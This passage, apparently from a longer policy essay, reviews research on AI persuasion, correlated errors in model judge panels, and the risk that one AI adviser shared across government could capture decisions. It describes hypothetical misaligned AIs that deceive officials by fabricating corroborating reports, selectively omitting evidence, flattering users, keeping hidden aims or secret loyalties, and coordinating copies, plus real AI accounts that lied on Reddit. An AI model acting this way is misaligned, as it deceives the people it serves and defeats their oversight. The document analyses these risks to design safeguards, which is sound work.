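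The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much, even though participants could easily tell it was meant to persuade them. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that was a shift of about 1 percentage point compared with 21.

Quiet persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people using the modified chatbot never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussions. The arguments also had little effect when they appeared. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign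 of the effect growing. Participants also noticed some bias and became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

This is good evidence against the idea that brief, hidden remarks add up over weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a sponsor that openly repeats the whole argument before every vote, which Velez and colleagues did not test. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust compared with the months or years that officials might rely on an AI adviser.

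### Why large effects have not appeared in elections

Sceptics accept the experiments but doubt that they predict much about politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. In an estimate he cites, AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional methods but not dramatically so, costing $48 to $75 per persuaded voter instead of $100 once the cost of reaching people is included.

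Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Some campaigns also used AI chatbots to text voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 targeted.

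Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT but attracted almost no real audience, and sometimes replied to their own posts because no one else did. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to listen.

The election results are weak evidence about AI conversations, because most of the spending went on advertisements and a party can lose for reasons unrelated to its advertising. The reply rates are more informative. They support Simon's view that very few voters will spend long talking to a campaign's chatbot, but they don't measure how far the people who did talk changed their minds.

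Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users did. They also lied freely, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Linch still thinks current AI is probably between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and attracting attention. He gives more weight to the small effects seen in the real world than to experiments, although he notes that published studies usually test outdated models.

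The sceptics' best argument, that it is hard to get people's attention, applies much less to a committee than to an electorate. Five officials must hear from the sponsor as part of their job, and the cost of reaching them hardly matters to a company with a large project at stake. In that respect they are more like the participants in the experiments than like voters who ignore a text message. Simon's other point, that a settled view is hard to change, may matter more, because an official who has taken a public position has a reason to keep it.

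### Officials with something to lose

None of these experiments tested whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to give up at most a bonus of a few pounds. The neighbours in Dal Bó's example would each lose $10,000 if they approved the developer's plan, and an official who approves a bad project may lose an election or a career. Researchers could test something closer to these cases by giving participants a larger sum that they would forfeit if they voted yes.

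The experiments also don't show whether the same people resist every attempt. If every opponent has a 48% chance of giving way in each conversation, and those who give way stay persuaded, then after three conversations each, an opponent would have an 86% chance of having given way, and the sponsor would have a 47% chance of winning all five. If instead 48% of people give way in the first conversation and the rest never do, two more conversations would change nothing, and the sponsor's chance of winning all five would stay at 2.5%. Both possibilities fit the published conversion rate. Telling them apart would take an experiment in which the same opponents hear the case for the same proposal several times.

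## Panels and votes when the arguments come from AI

The persuasion experiments tested one listener at a time. Whether AI could win over a whole panel also depends on who else the members hear and how they combine their opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied both factors with 507 people and more than 75,000 judgements by AI models. They wanted to know whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by listening to two such systems argue.

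The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements. Others read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposite statements. Participants then answered again, and some also discussed the question in a group.

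| What people heard or did | Counted | Right before | Right after AI arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, one side | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Two AIs, opposite sides | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Two AIs, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Two AIs, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
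| Two AIs, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Two AIs, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

### One advocate or two

Questioning a single advocate did not make people more accurate, but many people changed their answers. Of the 80 people who questioned one, 16 switched from the false statement to the true one and 18 switched the other way. The switches probably cancelled out because the researchers had each advocate argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73.

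After the debates, 19 of 92 people corrected a wrong answer and only four gave up a right one. Among people who started with the right answer, 44% gave it up after hearing one AI, compared with 11% after hearing two. This may be the study's most useful result for committees, because it suggests that hearing an opposing AI protects members who are already right.

The comparison is imperfect. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. People also chatted with the lone advocate but only read the debate. The debaters had to defend assigned statements, whereas a real sponsor could choose the false claims that are hardest to refute.

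### Combining the answers

Most of the improvement came from the debates, even though the voting results look best in the table. People in the three experiments that supplied the voters were right about 59% of the time on average after reading a debate. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, and the groups did almost exactly that well. The extra gain from weighting votes by confidence came from two of the 72 groups.

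Carro and colleagues simulated the votes by putting people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and calculating how each group would have voted. Because the voting figures count group decisions and the discussion figures count individual answers, the study can't show that voting beats discussion. Three to ten minutes of discussion did not improve individual accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), though it raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

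Every group had heard two AIs argue against each other, and nobody tested what a vote does when one AI addresses the whole panel. This is the most important limit for the question of capture. Voting could make matters worse in that case, because majority rule amplifies whichever way the members lean. If an AI arguing for a false claim leaves each member with a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right only 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, even if the members' errors are independent. Weighting votes by confidence could make this worse, since the lone advocate made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

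An experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would recruit five-person panels and have one AI argue for the same false claim to every member. Some panels would vote without discussion, and others would discuss the claim before a final vote. In a third set, one member would also receive an opposing brief. Every member would vote privately after hearing the AI, and members of panels that held a discussion would vote privately again afterwards. The researchers could then estimate ρ and count how often all five members accepted the claim. Detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 50% to 30% would take about 90 panels, or 450 people, for each arrangement. Further panels would need to hear the AI argue for true claims, to check that an arrangement doesn't simply make members reject everything.

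### Conformity among model judges

An institution could also use AI models as approvers, much as software developers already use panels of models to grade other models' work. Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Because the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers created disagreement by instructing some judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and others a false one. They then built panels of three or seven judges in which one side had a majority of one. After the debate, the judges exchanged arguments for three rounds.

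Discussion mostly moved judges toward the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in to the majority, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels where the majority held the correct belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

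In uniform panels of seven, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five different models, where 11.1% of correct minority judges gave way and 27.8% of mistaken ones did. Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% and lowered it in uniform panels from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the researchers also gave the judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement. Judges told to hold a belief may also cling to it for reasons that wouldn't apply to a belief they had formed themselves.

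Conformity gives a sponsor a way to influence a decision without persuading the decider directly. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a final decision after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had been secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models remained accurate when one or two of the five had these instructions, but their accuracy collapsed when three did. When all five did, one model's accuracy fell below 10%. Accuracy also fell further when the opposing models were more capable or made longer arguments. The deciding models were older ones, but a reasoning model in the same position was similarly vulnerable. A sponsor who controlled three of an AI official's five advisers might therefore control most of its decisions.

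### What a panel of models is worth

Model judges can make the same errors even if they never communicate. In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang asked each model the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies, and took the majority answer. On a test of choosing the better of two responses, the error correlation (ρ) was between 0.94 and 0.97 for models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for those from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with a single answer and 48.2% with a majority vote of five.

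Yang and colleagues then checked whether ρ could explain the panels' results. They used a beta distribution to let a judge's chance of being right vary from question to question, as in the earlier example of proposals that vary in how convincing they are. Predictions that assumed independent judges were typically wrong about panel accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points. With the measured ρ, the error fell below one point. However, the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes they were explaining, so this close fit does not test how well the model predicts new votes. In this model, five judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 84% accuracy by majority vote if they are independent, but only 71% if ρ is 0.7.

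The effective size of a panel follows from ρ. When n votes have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges at ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to 9/6.6, or about 1.4, independent judges. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

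| Judges | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| No limit | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

### Whether different vendors help

Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that combining different models to write software made them fail together less often, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. The paper calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and check their work against the same tests.

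Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well a panel of nine models from seven developers could judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (0.44) than between models from different ones (0.39), and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

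When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. An official who sees nine approvals from seven companies' models could therefore be far too confident. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of questions. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats people as interchangeable, ignoring any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, and because it counts whatever most of 100 people chose as the "right" answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

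Different types of models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with a "decision model" that returns probabilities instead of text. When the decision model was wrong but most confident, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Many of these answers were counted as wrong because they disagreed with human ratings, and the models tended to give lower marks than people did, so some of the overlap reflects shared strictness. But the language models were recent ones from three vendors, which makes the problem hard to dismiss as a weakness of older models.

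Panels can do worse than their best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote gives no way to tell which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

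The correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026) proved this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and then compared predicted with actual joint failures. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. In a smaller pool, choosing one model per provider did not remove the gap. Some of the 17 failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong together. Even so, the result is consistent with a common cause that keeps the rate of joint failure above some minimum.

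Adding one check of a different kind may therefore achieve more than adding several models, but an independent checker is much more useful with a veto than with an ordinary vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that in a panel with an odd number of judges, replacing one judge's vote with the result of an outside check can change a majority decision only if the panel is split by a single vote. Suppose a common cause wins over all five models on a panel 10% of the time. Replacing one of them with an independent checker who gives way 30% of the time leaves that risk at 10% under majority rule, because the other four are still a majority. A unanimity rule gives the checker a veto, which lowers the risk to 3%.

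A sponsor might also gain by writing its proposal with the same kind of model that will judge it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open-weight models. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did, even though no judge assessed its own text. Familiarity may partly explain this, since models found text from their own family easier to predict. This modest preference could decide a close vote, and every judge on a panel drawn from one family would share it.

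### AI members in human groups

AI models can influence a group just by taking part, without trying to persuade anyone. Chen, Liu and colleagues showed this in September 2026 in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using a description game. Each group had 24 players. One group was all human, and the others included 3, 8, 12 or 18 AI players. In each of 40 rounds, players were paired at random, and both members of a pair described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more when the two were more similar.

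With three AI players, the group agreed slightly more closely than the all-human group and still described the shape in human terms, such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve, agreement weakened. With 18, agreement recovered, but the players now described the shape in terms of triangles and squares. The AI players had no instructions to promote a description. They started with similar sentences and changed them less than people did, so people who wanted to match their partners moved towards the AI players' wording. People in groups with more AI players were less satisfied with the final description.

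The study involved 127 people, but only 79 took part in this main comparison, which had a single group for each share of AI players. The group with 18 AI players included only six people. The other 48 people played in follow-up tests with eight AI players per group. Small accidents early in a game can decide which description wins, so the exact shares of AI players at which AI helps, disrupts or takes over are very uncertain.

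The players also had a financial reason to agree, and no description was correct. The experiment therefore shows that people will adopt an AI's wording when they are paid to agree, but it doesn't show that they will approve a bad proposal. Committees also have to agree on shared terms, though, such as what counts as a "serious incident", and those terms can determine which proposals look reasonable. A rule that covers only persuasive messages would miss this kind of influence.

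### Voting separately or talking first

Voting separately keeps one member's mistake from spreading to the others, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all already share. Discussion before the vote can correct mistakes, but it also lets a majority pressure someone who is right into giving in. In tests by Carro and colleagues, discussion made people more confident but not more accurate.

Discussion had little chance to help in those tests, because everyone in a group had read the same debate and the rules forbade outside research, so members had few new facts to offer one another. In a real committee, one member may have phoned a source, and another may know that a similar project failed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Joaquín Navajas and others in which short discussions in small groups did improve collective accuracy.

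Discussion can also reveal the sponsor's methods, and some schemes for privately persuading a committee fail if members can compare what they were told. Five members who each had a tailored conversation with the AI might discover that it made them incompatible promises, or that their five apparently separate reasons to approve came from one source. None of the experiments measured whether discussion has this effect, or whether it leads to a better proposal than the one being considered.

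A committee can get some of both benefits by recording private votes before it talks and voting again afterwards. If a member changes sides, colleagues can ask whether a new fact persuaded them or they just went along with the majority. The early vote also shows what members thought before the loudest or most confident of them spoke.

The model panels that had to reach consensus could not finish without choosing an answer, so the minority had to give way or persuade the rest. But a body that needs unanimous approval can end without agreement, so a lone dissenter is safer there, provided the chair doesn't prolong the meeting until everyone says yes.

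## One AI adviser serving every branch of government

Governments are moving towards having one AI advise every member of a deciding body. In 2025 and 2026, legislatures, courts and ministries gave their staff the same few commercial chatbots. If legislators, judges and agency heads all consult one model, or copies of it, a fault in that model could mislead bodies that share no members, voters or budget.

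### Who uses what

Staff in the US Congress have taken up AI quickly and with little supervision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and that staff were using about half of them by August 2026. Both chambers also allow ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House allows Claude. Aides draft amendments with these tools, and one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. House guidance forbids staff to let AI finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked could name a case of formal discipline. Every Senate employee can use Copilot and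 have a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to a memo in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The memo recommends Copilot for tasks including research and briefing material.

The Pentagon has moved faster. It opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, when the department had 80,000 AI users. That number reached 1.5 million in June, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.7 million by the start of September, according to Fortune (2026), out of a workforce of about three million. The platform began with only Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. Lopez described this in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion".

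American judges are more cautious. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. They preferred the AI in legal research services to general chatbots. With so few replies, the true shares could be quite different.

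Britain comes closest to having one product, Microsoft Copilot, in every branch. In Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a member calls Copilot "the only AI that we are allowed to use" and asks how far it reflects Parliament's priorities instead of Microsoft's. Judges and civil servants in the Ministry of Justice have secure versions, according to a minister's written answer (Sackman 2025, *Courts*). The tax authority bought 32,000 licences, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. Parliament's own use is still small. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies 2026) gives a target of 1,000 active users of the full version by April 2027.

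Japan built a single AI platform for its ministries. The Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”* (2026) announced access for about 100,000 staff from 29 May and set a goal of about 180,000. Officials can use it to draft the government's answers to questions from parliament, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants.

These figures measure access better than influence. An aide who uses Copilot to tidy a press release isn't using it to choose a policy, and Microsoft can change which models Copilot uses. No government yet has one AI advising on every approval. But a government could reach that point without anyone deciding on it, if each office kept buying the most convenient product and relied on it a little more each year.

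### From persuasion tools to a trusted adviser

Writers on AI risk worried about persuasion before most people had used a chatbot. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) argued that AI could do great harm by making human persuaders more effective, even if no AI had goals of its own. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) also examined the subject.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, applies the worry to government. It argues that people should picture an adviser who is nearly always right, instead of the salesman with a clever pitch they imagine now. A footnote credits the blogger Dynomight with the similar conclusion that an AI would have plenty of time to earn trust, would be everywhere, and would be painful to give up.

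The post describes a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is trying to convince officials of particular falsehoods, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with its training or because it seeks power. In the main example, the AI tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now other evidence seems to support the AI. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, graphs in a think tank's report appear to show that the adviser's foreign policy advice was poor, and angry constituents are demanding action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. But AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the constituents' emails. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's defence,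 the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

The author thinks most officials in this position would never look for the lie, because it would arrive "already corroborated by six other sources" that all trace back to the same AI. Circular reporting misled the analysts of Iraq's weapons in a similar way, but the AI could also choose which reports officials read, which the informant Curveball could not do. The AI might not need to say anything false, since it could stress some evidence and leave out the rest.

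The example also shows the limits of a good track record. If an official has checked 100 surprising claims and found the AI right about 99 of them, it is reasonable to believe the next one, provided the AI treats important and unimportant questions alike. But an AI with a hidden aim could be honest about everything except the few decisions that mattered to that aim, and its record would look just as good.

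The author describes a deliberately pessimistic case and claims only that such an AI could persuade most people of something slightly outside normal opinion. Nobody has shown that a model in government use has a hidden aim of this kind. The argument is still useful for planning, because if officials waited for proof, they might be getting most of their information from the AI by the time it came.

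### What reach adds to a lobbyist's powers

A lobbyist who met eight members of Congress a day, for an hour each, would need 67 working days to see all 535. Copies of one AI model could hold all those conversations in the same hour and talk to the members' staff as well. Officials know whom a lobbyist represents and can discount what they hear, but they go to an AI adviser themselves, often before they have formed an opinion.

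A lobbyist who tells one senator that a project will create jobs in her state, and tells another that it will cut spending there, risks being caught if the two senators talk. Copies of an AI that shared a memory could keep track of what each office had heard. Even without shared memory, copies of the same model tend to give similar answers, so officials who compare answers may mistake agreement for independent confirmation.

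Tailoring the argument to each person probably matters least, because it added less than half a point in the persuasion experiments. The effect could be larger for an adviser in daily use, which would have much more information about an official than the models in those experiments had about participants. But tailoring also makes the adviser's stories less consistent, so officials who compare them have more discrepancies to notice.

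### One AI on both sides of a dispute

Suppose a ministry wants to renew a contract for software that assesses disability benefit claims, and the company that sells the software also makes the AI that the whole government uses. Ministry officials use the AI to write the case for renewal. A parliamentary committee uses it to prepare questions, and a judge uses it to summarise a legal challenge by a rejected claimant. In all three documents, the AI leaves out evidence that the software wrongly rejects many people.

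A commenter on the post asked how AI advisers would differ from human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field without destroying democracies. The author replied that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether to believe what they hear. In the benefits dispute, for example, the ministry and the claimant would normally have separate lawyers. Professional rules generally stop one lawyer from representing both sides, but no comparable rule stops both sides from using the same chatbot.

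The commenter added that the real problem was the temptation to defer to a very competent AI, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. That seems right, and it means that experiments in which an AI argues with a stranger for 15 minutes measure only part of the risk.

Officials also have an interest in resisting anyone who tries to control them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an argument from the author's friend that people notice new ways of gaining power and push back. The paper answers that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte still took over states, so an AI could help someone do the same. These examples prove that resistance can fail, but they are little evidence of how often it does, and the paper concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. In the benefits dispute, opposition members of the committee may badly want to embarrass the minister, so they will press the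 AI for weaknesses in the contract. That won't help them if the AI withholds the evidence and they look nowhere else.

Rival AIs could help if the committee uses another company's model, but the post's author doubts that they will always be willing or able to expose one another. A second AI can find the rejected claimants only if it can read the original records, because the ministry's summary leaves out the evidence. Models from different companies also share many errors, as the tests of model panels showed.

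Developers may also restrict what their models advocate, as Microsoft already does with Copilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Copilot refused a congressional aide's request to criticise politicians, and Davies says it blocked a British MP from writing a newsletter. Filters like these reduce open advocacy, but they wouldn't detect an omission from a summary. They also apply one company's idea of what counts as political to every office, and in the benefits dispute that company also sells the software. Opposition members usually need to criticise the government more than the government needs to criticise them, so a filter that treats all parties alike could still favour whoever is in power.

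The most encouraging reply is that officials tell each other what they find. Suppose each official thoroughly checks an independently chosen 5% of what the AI tells them. If the AI tells the same lie to five officials, there is a 23% chance that at least one will catch it. If it tells 100 officials, the chance is over 99%. An AI that tried to deceive a whole government would therefore be much more likely to be exposed than one that deceived a single minister.

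This protection works only if officials check the AI's claims against another source. Anyone who discovers the lie must also convince the others before they act on it. In the benefits dispute, the ministry, the committee and the judge could compare their summaries and find no differences. The claimant is most likely to contradict the summaries, because she knows what happened to her and can tell the judge directly.

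### Flattery and hidden aims

An AI can also distort advice just to please the person who asked. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to make that person feel well off. The AI therefore slants its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who expect this can correct for the slant, but they still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. People who underestimate the slant mistake it for information, and people with opposing politics end up with beliefs that are further apart.

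Egorov and Sonin study individuals, but the idea extends to a committee. Suppose five members always vote as their AI advises. Three hope a project is good and two hope it is bad. In each conversation, a flattering AI has an independent 40% chance of telling the member what they want to hear, and otherwise tells the truth. When the project is bad, a promoting AI has a 10% chance of telling all five that it is good.

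| Adviser | Bad project passes by majority | Bad project passes by unanimity | Good project passes by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flattering | 6% | 0% | 36% |
| Promoting | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Under unanimity, the flattering AI produces deadlock. The two sceptics always hear the truth about a bad project and stop it, but for 64% of good projects, at least one of them hears false bad news. The promoting AI pushes all the members the same way, so a stricter decision rule gives no protection. Only the promoting AI could give a captor control over what the committee approves, though deadlock would suit a captor who wanted to prevent change.

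Flattery does more harm when members want the same thing. If all five hoped the project was good, a majority would approve a bad one 32% of the time on the flattering AI's advice. An AI that was only trying to please could therefore misinform every chamber and court in the same direction if one party controlled them all.

### Checks that need the same understanding

Many checks work only if someone can tell good advice from bad. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers what happens when people can't, by imagining an AI far more capable than any human institution. The AI has legal authority over a limited matter, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and human institutions keep the power to overrule or dismiss it.

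A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders, compare inflation with the official target and replace the leadership through new appointments. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI the checks would instead weaken together, because reading its reasons, questioning it and deciding whether to punish it all depend on the overseers' own limited ability to evaluate its work.

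The conclusion partly follows from how Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability, as one where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. It is still useful to know that the checks would fail together, but the paper can't show how close any real system is to that point. Rost also assumes a single AI and accepts that several AIs with different objectives might change the result.

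An adviser has no legal authority, which should make it easier to control, but one that every official always follows is making the decisions in practice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score calculated by a company's secret method when sentencing. The court required warnings about the score's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost thinks the line between advising and deciding holds when judges can still form their own view, but questions whether it would hold if the gap between adviser and judge were much wider.

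Officials can judge some advice by its results without understanding the reasoning behind it. This works best when the advice is frequent and its outcomes are visible, as with tax revenue forecasts. It works badly for decisions such as going to war or rewriting a constitution, where a government may have no earlier results to learn from.

### When nobody needs persuading

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI might not have to persuade officials. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obeyed the leader replaced these people, the leader could ignore their objections. Forethought describes systems far more capable than those of 2025, in positions that governments have not yet given to AI.

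In the earlier example based on Seoul, an order passing through five people, each 80% likely to comply, succeeded 33% of the time. If AI systems that always obey replaced three of the five, the figure would rise to 64%. If all five were copies of one model with an 80% chance of obeying the order, it would succeed 80% of the time, because the copies would all make the same decision.

The same uniformity could protect a constitution. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them at every level of government, and it could not be threatened with arrest or the loss of a career. Forethought accepts that governments will face pressure to make AI follow the law, but it worries about systems that must obey both the law and the head of state without clear instructions on which comes first. It also worries about secret loyalties that testing misses.

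Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, thinks power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said checks and balances had evolved to work at human speeds and might not cope with much faster AI. She expects courts and journalists to need AI to keep up with the volume of information. But she said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI didn't advance beyond its level at the time.

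### Remedies and their costs

Governments could use AI advisers from different suppliers in different branches. Suppose any one AI has a 5% chance of misleading the officials who use it on an important question. If three branches share one AI, it misleads all three 5% of the time. If each branch uses a different AI and the AIs' faults are independent, they mislead all three branches on only about one question in 8,000. But if one percentage point of each AI's 5% came from a fault common to all three, they would mislead all three branches on about 1% of questions.

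Using three independent suppliers instead of one makes it harder to push a bad measure through every branch. It also makes it easier to block a good one, because the chance that at least one branch gets misleading advice rises from 5% to 14%.

Forethought recommends several independent providers for critical systems, and Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best AI available. These aims conflict if one company's model is clearly the best, because every branch would then need the same model. A legislature with a different, weaker model might be more independent but less able to challenge the executive. House officials adopted AI partly to avoid falling behind in this way.

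Offering several models on one platform doesn't guarantee diversity, because most users may choose the same one. Japan is adding domestic models to its platform. Staff compare unlabelled answers from different models and pick the answer they prefer, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. This is a sensible test of convenience, but it could favour models that tell people what they want to hear.

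Who buys the AI also matters. In an earlier written answer, Sackman said that the Judicial Office, which is part of Britain's Ministry of Justice, had bought 300 Copilot licences for senior judges. The judiciary sets its own rules on AI, and there is no sign that the ministry used the purchase to influence a case. But Madison's argument about judges' pay also applies to their advisers. A court is safer if the government whose decisions it reviews cannot choose or withdraw its advisers. Separate contracts would cost more, and suppliers might still not be independent, because a company that earns most of its government revenue from the executive has a reason not to offend it. Fears of retaliation have some basis. In 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", DefenseScoop reported.

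Copies of an AI would find it harder to coordinate their stories if they didn't share a memory. The post's author recommends avoiding huge government-wide memory banks. Britain's Parliament had a related problem when it tested the full version of Copilot. According to Davies, it paused the rollout because the tool might reveal privileged material through old document-sharing links. Separating the copies makes an adviser less useful, since each office has to explain the same background again. It also can't remove an aim the copies already share, and they could still leave messages for one another in ordinary documents.

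An office could assign a second AI, or a person, to argue against each important recommendation. In the debate experiments, people who started with the right answer abandoned it much less often when they heard both sides. The opponent should come from another supplier and work from the original evidence, because an AI with a hidden aim could write a deliberately weak objection to its own advice. This takes time, and the post's author fears that officials who see two trusted AIs disagree may simply pick a favourite. An official who distrusts all AI advice will work more slowly than rivals who accept it, so no office has much incentive to be careful alone.

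Evidence gives the strongest protection when people gather it without AI, as the inspectors did in Iraq. Staff can visit a site, telephone a witness or read the original records. Checking everything this way would use up most of the time that AI saves, so an office might check a random sample. If it fully checked 10% of its AI summaries, an AI that distorted 50 of them in a year would have only a 0.5% chance of escaping notice, but one that distorted a single decisive summary would have a 90% chance. Offices therefore need to check every summary behind a major decision and sample the rest. Even then, witnesses and outside experts may rely on the same AI, so staff would have to ask them how they know what they claim.

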